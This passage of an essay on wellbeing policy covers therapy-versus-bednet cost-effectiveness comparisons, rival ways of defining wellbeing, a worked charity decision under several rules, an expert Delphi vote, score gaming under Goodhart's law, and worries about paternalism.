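If the neutral point is 5, the years of life saved count as a slight loss, and the 6 WELLBYs come entirely from the effects on grief and income. Few people would accept that saving a child from malaria does the child no good, which is another reason to doubt a neutral point that high.

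With the current estimate of 40 for StrongMinds, bednets do better if the neutral point is below about 2.9. The small surveys' answers about being alive or dead are all below that, though at 2.5 the lead is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. With GiveWell's figure of 17, bednets do better if the neutral point is below about 4.3.

These bednet figures are old, and the two organisations have handled the comparison differently. GiveWell chose a neutral point of 0.5 and concluded that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as further funding for bednets. The Happier Lives Institute made the Against Malaria Foundation its second top charity in 2023, but its current comparison of 27 charities does not include bednets. It plans to revisit its bednet analysis and notes that nobody has good direct evidence of how malaria affects survivors' wellbeing.

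GiveWell also repeated its comparison using disability-adjusted life years, which count years lost to illness and early death. It then estimated that StrongMinds was about 20% as cost-effective as bednets, compared with 25% when it used life satisfaction. Changing the measure therefore affected the result much less than the guesses about households, duration and honest answers did.

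## Promoting wellbeing without an agreed definition

GiveWell's comparison of therapy with bednets gave much the same result in either unit, so GiveWell didn't have to decide what wellbeing is. The city that offered jobs to the unemployed couldn't avoid that question, because the jobs improved how people judged their lives but not how they felt. Anyone in the city's position has to promote wellbeing while its definition is still in dispute.

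Promoting wellbeing without an agreed definition can be reasonable. People used thermometers for some two centuries before physicists worked out what temperature is, and they improved the instruments and the theories in turn. Some philosophers want to study wellbeing in the same way. Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, doubts that the comparison holds, because calling something wellbeing, unlike calling it hot, implies that it is worth having. No instrument can detect whether a thing is worth having, so people will have to argue about what is good for them. This seems right, but people can act before they settle that argument, as a nurse does when relieving a patient's pain without a theory of wellbeing.

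### Three kinds of imprecision

The definition of wellbeing could be unsettled in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

- **Uncertainty.** One theory may be true although we don't know which. Ruth, whose husband is deceiving her, is then either doing well or not, and we are unsure. The remedy is to look for better arguments and meanwhile to hedge.
- **Vagueness.** The concept may have blurred borders, as "tall" does. Nobody has overlooked a fact that would settle whether a man of 178 cm is tall, and there may be no such fact about whether a grown son's success is part of his mother's wellbeing. A statistical office can draw a line somewhere and check whether its results change when it moves the line.
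- **Ambiguity.** People may use one word for different things. The remedy is to say which one is meant.

Some ambiguity is deliberate. The famous ranking in the World Happiness Report uses life evaluations, not feelings. Plant quotes John Helliwell, an editor of the report, who grants that "subjective wellbeing" is the more precise term but says it lacks the "convening power" of "happiness".

Confusing the three leads to mistakes. An official who is 60% confident in hedonism and 40% confident in a preference theory can weigh one against the other. But it makes no sense to divide confidence this way between a hospital's definition and a town planner's if the hospital and the planner are talking about different things.

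### Letting the measure vary with the setting

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks that what counts as wellbeing depends on the setting. In *Well-Being and Pluralism*, Mitchell and Alexandrova compare a palliative care nurse with an urban planner. The nurse might ask how a dying patient feels, while the planner might look at whether residents can reach parks, sports facilities and public services. Asking about sports facilities wouldn't help the nurse, because they have no bearing on the patient's wellbeing. They accept that all uses of the word share a thin core, something like how a person is doing, but think this core is too thin to measure until somebody specifies it for a particular purpose.

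Children are one of Alexandrova's main examples. A toddler can't answer a life satisfaction question, and a measure of pleasure would ignore that childhood is partly preparation for later life. In a 2017 book Alexandrova proposed that children do well when they develop the abilities they will need and engage with the world as children should, for instance with curiosity and emotional security. A children's ministry that accepted this would track language and attachment as well as mood, rather than just shorten the adult questionnaire. A charity for people with a skin disease would ask about different things. *Defining well-being in psoriasis* describes a survey of patients and health professionals that began with 27 possible components of wellbeing, including itching, visible lesions and satisfaction with treatment.

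Local measures run into trouble when someone has to compare the children with the patients. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, agrees that a minister of health or education can often manage with a local measure, but argues that a prime minister dividing a budget between health, education and defence needs to know how they compare in their effect on overall wellbeing. Mitchell and Alexandrova allow general concepts for particular purposes, so they could reply that setting a national budget is one more setting, with a general measure of its own. That reply concedes a lot, because the budget measure would have to settle how much a child's vocabulary matters compared with a patient's itching, and the attraction of local measures was that nobody had to answer such questions.

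Fumagalli also thinks the examples prove less than they seem to. The nurse and the planner may use different measures because each can affect only part of the same thing, just as a mechanic checks a car's brakes and a painter checks its bodywork. Alexandrova dismisses "left foot in November well-being" as absurd, but Fumagalli complains that contextualists have given no criterion for telling absurd concepts from useful ones. This dispute makes little difference to the nurse, who would ask the same questions either way, but it matters to anyone combining the nurse's results with the planner's.

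### Deferring to people's own values

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed in 2015 that a government should promote whatever the people affected see as good for them, without taking sides between theories of wellbeing. It would promote pleasure for people who value pleasure and excellence for people who value excellence. They count people's values rather than their preferences, because values are more robust, and they include only values that concern the person's own welfare. This is a view about how to treat citizens, not a theory of wellbeing, and they accept that it will sometimes fail to promote what is actually good for people.

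A charity that followed them would first ask the people it wants to help what matters to how well their own lives go. Suppose it plans to pay young villagers to move to a city, where wages are higher. If most of the villagers say that living near their families matters more than higher wages, the charity should look for ways to raise incomes in the village.

Hersch objects that one can't tell which of a person's values concern her own welfare without some idea of what welfare is. For example, a woman who values looking after her elderly father may see this as part of a good life for herself, or as a duty that makes her own life harder. If it is a duty, the policy shouldn't count it as her wellbeing. The charity could let her say which it is, but she may never have separated the two, and her answer may then depend on how the charity words the question.

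Hersch raises a related problem for the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of their own good, and are choosing for their own benefit. Hausman relies on widely accepted beliefs about wellbeing, not a theory, to tell when these conditions hold. But similar beliefs can justify trusting life satisfaction scores in suitable conditions. When choices and scores both meet their conditions but support different policies, Hausman's approach doesn't show whether to follow the choices or the scores.

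Hersch grants that none of this matters where people's values and the main theories all support the same policy. Haybron and Tiberius expect such agreement to be common. Their proposal is most secure in these cases, but a government also has less need of it here than where values and theories conflict.

### One measure for every decision

The economist Richard Layard takes the opposite view. Mitchell and Alexandrova report that he argued at a 2019 OECD conference that without a single concept for judging everything, "you can't claim to have a coherent set of policies". *A happy choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which Layard co-wrote, argues for wellbeing as the goal of government and stresses citizens' own evaluations of their lives. A finance ministry that followed this advice would rank hospitals, buses and prisons on a single list by cost per WELLBY.

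A shared measure also lets people learn from each other's results. *Well-being as a primary endpoint in clinical trials* cites a 2016 review that found 99 different measures of adult wellbeing, and warns that trials using different measures are hard to compare.

But a ministry can be consistent without pursuing a single good. One that always treated three points of mood as worth two points of life satisfaction would be just as consistent as one that counted only life satisfaction. A ministry can also be consistently wrong, as Layard would presumably say of one that judged everything by national income. Plant points out that for a hedonist, relying on life satisfaction alone is like caring only about how happy people are on Tuesdays, because the pleasant feeling of being satisfied with one's life is just one of many pleasant feelings.

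Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, who built an index from people's trade-offs, replied to Frijters and colleagues in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*. They want governments to collect self-reported wellbeing data routinely, but they don't think the data are ready to compete with economic indicators, partly because single questions don't seem comprehensive enough. Layard's argument also seems better read this way, because the need for comparable results is a good reason for every ministry to ask the same question but a much weaker reason to base every decision on the answers.

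### Dividing the work between philosophers and scientists

Fumagalli starts from an older idea, that philosophers should work out what wellbeing is and scientists should then measure it. Critics say that science would never start if it had to wait for philosophers to agree. In Fumagalli's looser version of this division, philosophers should produce theories that bear on actual research, and researchers may use more than one theory when evaluating a policy.

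How easy something is to measure can affect which measure researchers use, but not what wellbeing is. For example, it is easier to find out what people want than what they would want if they were well informed, but that doesn't make what they actually want a better account of wellbeing. A ministry may reasonably prefer a rough measure based on a more plausible account of wellbeing to a precise measure based on a less plausible one.

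Under this arrangement, a ministry assessing a new clinic would name the theory behind each measure and then check where the theories agree. Hedonists value health because illness feels bad, and preference theorists value it because people want it, so both consider the clinic good for its patients. Fumagalli thinks such agreement is common enough to settle many decisions.

Promoting wellbeing without an agreed definition doesn't settle whether to choose better health or greater happiness when the two conflict. Fumagalli concedes that such trade-offs complicate matters, but replies that every other approach has the same difficulty. That isn't quite true, because Layard's single measure does give an answer, though perhaps a wrong one, and a minister with a budget deadline may prefer a doubtful answer to none.

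As a compromise, Hersch proposes counting "endorsed veridical experiences". Roughly, an experience adds to someone's wellbeing if the person endorses it and it matches reality. Ruth's enjoyment of her bookshop would count, but her contentment with her marriage would not, because she wrongly believes the marriage is faithful. Hersch claims only that people with different theories of wellbeing could accept this as a guide for policy, not that it is what wellbeing really is. A convinced hedonist who accepted it would still have to leave out Ruth's evenings at home, which feel as good to her as her days in the shop.

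### Four rules for one decision

In an invented case, a charity can afford either a social club or a training course for 100 unemployed adults. The two programmes cost the same and last a year, and trials have shown the average effect of each on three scales from 0 to 10. The third measures how far people have the things they most want.

| | Mood | Life satisfaction | Met preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
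| Social club | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Training course | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

The most cautious rule is to act only where all the accounts agree. Both programmes improve all three scores, so either is better than leaving the money in the bank. But the club scores higher on mood and the course scores higher on the other two, so the rule doesn't rank them. The rule is more useful earlier, when the charity can drop any option that another one beats on every account.

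The charity could instead weight each account by its credence, meaning how likely the charity thinks the account is to be true. Suppose its director gives hedonism 50%, life satisfaction theory 20% and preference-satisfaction theory 30%:

Club: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.57

Course: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.38

The club wins. Few people could defend credences as exact as these, but the director doesn't need them. If *h* is the credence in hedonism and the other two accounts share the rest equally, the club's lead is

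0.8*h* − 0.4(1 − *h*) = 1.2*h* − 0.4

which is positive whenever *h* is above one third. The director has only to decide whether hedonism is more or less likely than that.

A harder problem is that the calculation assumes a point of mood would be worth as much if hedonism is true as a point of life satisfaction would be if life satisfaction theory is true. Neither theory justifies this assumption. If a point of mood is worth only half as much, the club comes out ahead only if the director's credence in hedonism is above one half. The table also has no column for objective list theories, so a director who finds them plausible would need a fourth score.

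A dashboard displays the separate scores without a total. It suits a national statistical office, which has to report how people are doing but doesn't have to choose between options. Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe (2011) distinguish this use, monitoring progress, from designing policies and from appraising them. The charity does have to choose, so a dashboard only postpones the decision about how much each score should count. If its trustees pick the club, they have in effect judged that 0.8 points of mood outweigh 0.3 points of life satisfaction and 0.5 points of met preferences. They may never state that judgement, which makes it hard to challenge.

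Finally, the charity could take the weights from the participants' own trade-offs. If they value a point of mood and a point of life satisfaction equally, and a point of met preferences one and a half times as much, the course ranks higher: the club scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.5, and the course scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.75.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Act where all accounts agree | Fund one of them, but no ranking |
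| Weight by the director's credences | Social club |
| Dashboard | The trustees decide |
| Participants' trade-offs | Training course |

Using people's trade-offs is not neutral between the accounts. A hedonist thinks participants can be wrong about what is good for them, and has no reason to change the value of a pleasant afternoon because they would trade it for a certificate. The rule also risks double counting, because someone who badly wants to feel more cheerful will record the same improvement under both mood and met preferences.

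The charity could split the money and offer 50 places on each programme. The average gains across all 100 people would then be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.45, which isn't the worst result on any of the three accounts. But anyone with definite credences in the accounts will always rate splitting between the two programmes, so it can't beat the better one. Splitting makes more sense as a compromise between trustees who disagree.

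### Settling the definition by vote

Iasiello, van Agteren and colleagues (2026), a group led from Adelaide University, tried to reduce the disagreement by asking experts to vote. They published the results in *Nature Mental Health* as *A Delphi consensus study on the dimensions of positive mental health*. In a Delphi study, panel members answer questions in several rounds so that they can reconsider their answers. This panel had 122 experts from 11 disciplines, including psychiatry, economics, philosophy and theology.

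The experts rated 26 possible dimensions of positive mental health, from irrelevant to essential, and could suggest others. The list included the 19 dimensions that at least 75% of the experts supported. Six had more than 90% support: meaning and purpose, life satisfaction, self-acceptance, connection with others, autonomy and happiness.

A vote like this can establish a useful convention. The psychologist Todd Kashdan, a co-author of the study, writes in *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being* that a review had found 196 dimensions in the questionnaires researchers were using. If they all adopted the same 19, they could at least compare results. The vote is also evidence of what these experts believe, and anyone proposing a theory of wellbeing that left out friendship or happiness would need to explain why.

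But a vote can't make something good for people, just as astronomers' 2006 vote to stop calling Pluto a planet didn't change Pluto. Agreement among experts is a reason to believe a claim only if they have good grounds for it, and it is unclear why an economist or a psychiatrist would have better grounds than anyone else for thinking that autonomy is good in itself. The list also has no weights, so the charity still couldn't use it to choose between the club and the course.

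The panel was also narrow. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists identify 19 core dimensions of positive mental health* that only about 10% of the invited academics took part, and about 84% of those who did were Caucasian or European. Iasiello expects the list to reflect a Western view of wellbeing.

The exclusion of physical health depended on the voting rule. Most of the panel (62.8%) supported including it, and 62.5% supported including personal circumstances, so a 60% threshold would have let both in. The university's announcement, which Neuroscience News' *Experts Finally Agree on What “Wellbeing” Actually Means* reproduces, nevertheless says that health, income and housing were found to be drivers of positive mental health, not part of its definition.

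In the last round, the experts placed each of the 19 dimensions on a scale from 0, for something that drives positive mental health, to 100, for something that results from it. Autonomy averaged about 29 and a sense of safety about 32, while happiness and life satisfaction averaged about 74 and 72. Autonomy was therefore on the list even though the experts rated it as more of a driver than an outcome. The scale had no place for parts of positive mental health, as distinct from its causes and effects, although a definition needs to identify those parts. Iasiello told Dolan that the panel found it surprisingly hard to separate drivers from outcomes, and the missing category may be one reason.

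Positive mental health is also narrower than wellbeing. *Mental health pluralism* discusses definitions that treat the two as the same, but Ruth's case shows why they can differ. She would do well on most of the list, though the experts weren't asked whether her husband's affair makes her life worse.

Other panels have voted differently. In *Conceptualising good mental health for people with intellectual disabilities*, people with these disabilities rated the relevance of competencies at 4.12 on average, while mental health professionals rated it at 3.02. The two groups agreed fairly closely on most other topics. We would expect roughly this difference if people value abilities more when others tend to doubt that they have them. *A core outcome set for the wellbeing of healthcare professionals* put 137 candidates to its panel, including 13 on physical health and 4 on economic security. Alexandrova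 could take this variety as support, but it would also arise if wellbeing were the same everywhere and each panel cared most about the part it knew best.

The study's senior author, Dan Fassnacht, called the result "a scientifically agreed blueprint". Others involved describe it more modestly, which fits the evidence better. Kashdan calls it a first draft, and Iasiello says the main misinterpretation is to think of it as finished.

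### When the measure becomes the goal

Suppose the charity picks the training course and a funder offers to pay it for every point by which participants' life satisfaction rises. The charity then earns the same whether or not the higher scores reflect better lives, and some ways of raising scores without improving lives cost less. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

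The charity could raise people's ratings by lowering their expectations. If a trainer tells participants that people like them hardly ever find good jobs, someone who rated her life 5 because she hoped for a career may now rate it 6. Whether she is better off depends on the account of wellbeing, as it did when Daniel's standards changed after his accident. On Sumner's account she is no better off, even if she sincerely judges her life more favourably, because the trainer manipulated her.

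Coaching is easier to recognise. In 2008 the BBC reported on a recording in which staff at Kingston University in London urged psychology students to give high ratings in a national student survey, warning that a poor result would make their degrees worth less to employers. The students had little reason to complain, because they also stood to benefit from a high score. Participants in a popular course would also have little reason to complain about coaching if the course's funding depended on their answers.

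The charity could also change who answers. If ten people average 5 and the two unhappiest, who each score 2, drop out before the final survey, the average rises to 5.75 even though nobody's life has improved.

Managers and ministries can be honest and still neglect the benefits and people that a score leaves out. A manager who has to raise life satisfaction may cut the long lunch breaks in which participants make friends, if the breaks improve their mood but don't raise the score. National household surveys miss people in prisons and care homes, and babies can't answer questions, so a ministry rewarded for the average score has no incentive to help any of them.

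Funders can make all this harder by having outsiders collect the answers, following up everyone who started the course and recording a second measure that doesn't affect payment. Calibration questions would help less, because they wouldn't reveal whether a trainer had coached participants on the life satisfaction question alone. The simplest protection is to keep the stakes low. Nobody has much reason to coach respondents when a statistical office collects 5,000 anonymous answers, but a manager whose bonus depends on the answers of 30 clients has both a reason and the opportunity to coach them.

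### The worry about paternalism

Even when nobody manipulates the scores, a government that tries to raise them may be imposing its own idea of a good life. Hersch thinks a liberal democracy should normally avoid this, and it is the main reason for wanting a policy that doesn't depend on any theory of wellbeing.

Supporters of life satisfaction reply that their measure imposes nothing, because people judge their lives by their own standards. Mitchell and Alexandrova find this only thinly democratic, because people choose a number but have no say in the question. The interviewer doesn't discuss with them what wellbeing means to them, and they can't reject the idea that a life is something to be satisfied or dissatisfied with, like a product.

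Another reply, which Hersch attributes to Sam Wren-Lewis, is that people need psychological wellbeing whatever they want from life. A severely depressed person has trouble pursuing any goal, so a state that pays for treatment doesn't favour one way of living over another. This is a good defence of mental health services, but Hersch points out that it covers only psychological wellbeing, and only as a means to people's other aims. It wouldn't justify spending money to raise the life satisfaction of people who are already managing well.

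How the government uses its measure also matters. Offering Jayamma, the brick carrier in Kerala, a place on a moulding course relies on the judgement that the course would be good for her, though she has never asked for one. She can turn down the offer, whereas forcing her to attend would rely on the same judgement and take away her choice. The objection to paternalism is therefore strong against compulsion and much weaker against offers, although taxpayers fund the offers whether or not they share the government's view of a good life.

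Deferring completely to people's own evaluations is also a problem when they have adapted to oppression. Fumagalli argues that researchers then need a general idea of wellbeing in order to question what people say about their own lives. Critics of paternalism will find that alarming, since officials could use the same argument to dismiss any answer they disliked. One safeguard is to require specific evidence that a person's judgement is mistaken, such as a false belief about which jobs are open to women. Another is to let the people affected help write the questions. Patients with psoriasis helped define wellbeing for people with their disease, and a ministry could involve unemployed people in the same way before deciding whether its next programme should aim to improve their mood or their satisfaction with life.
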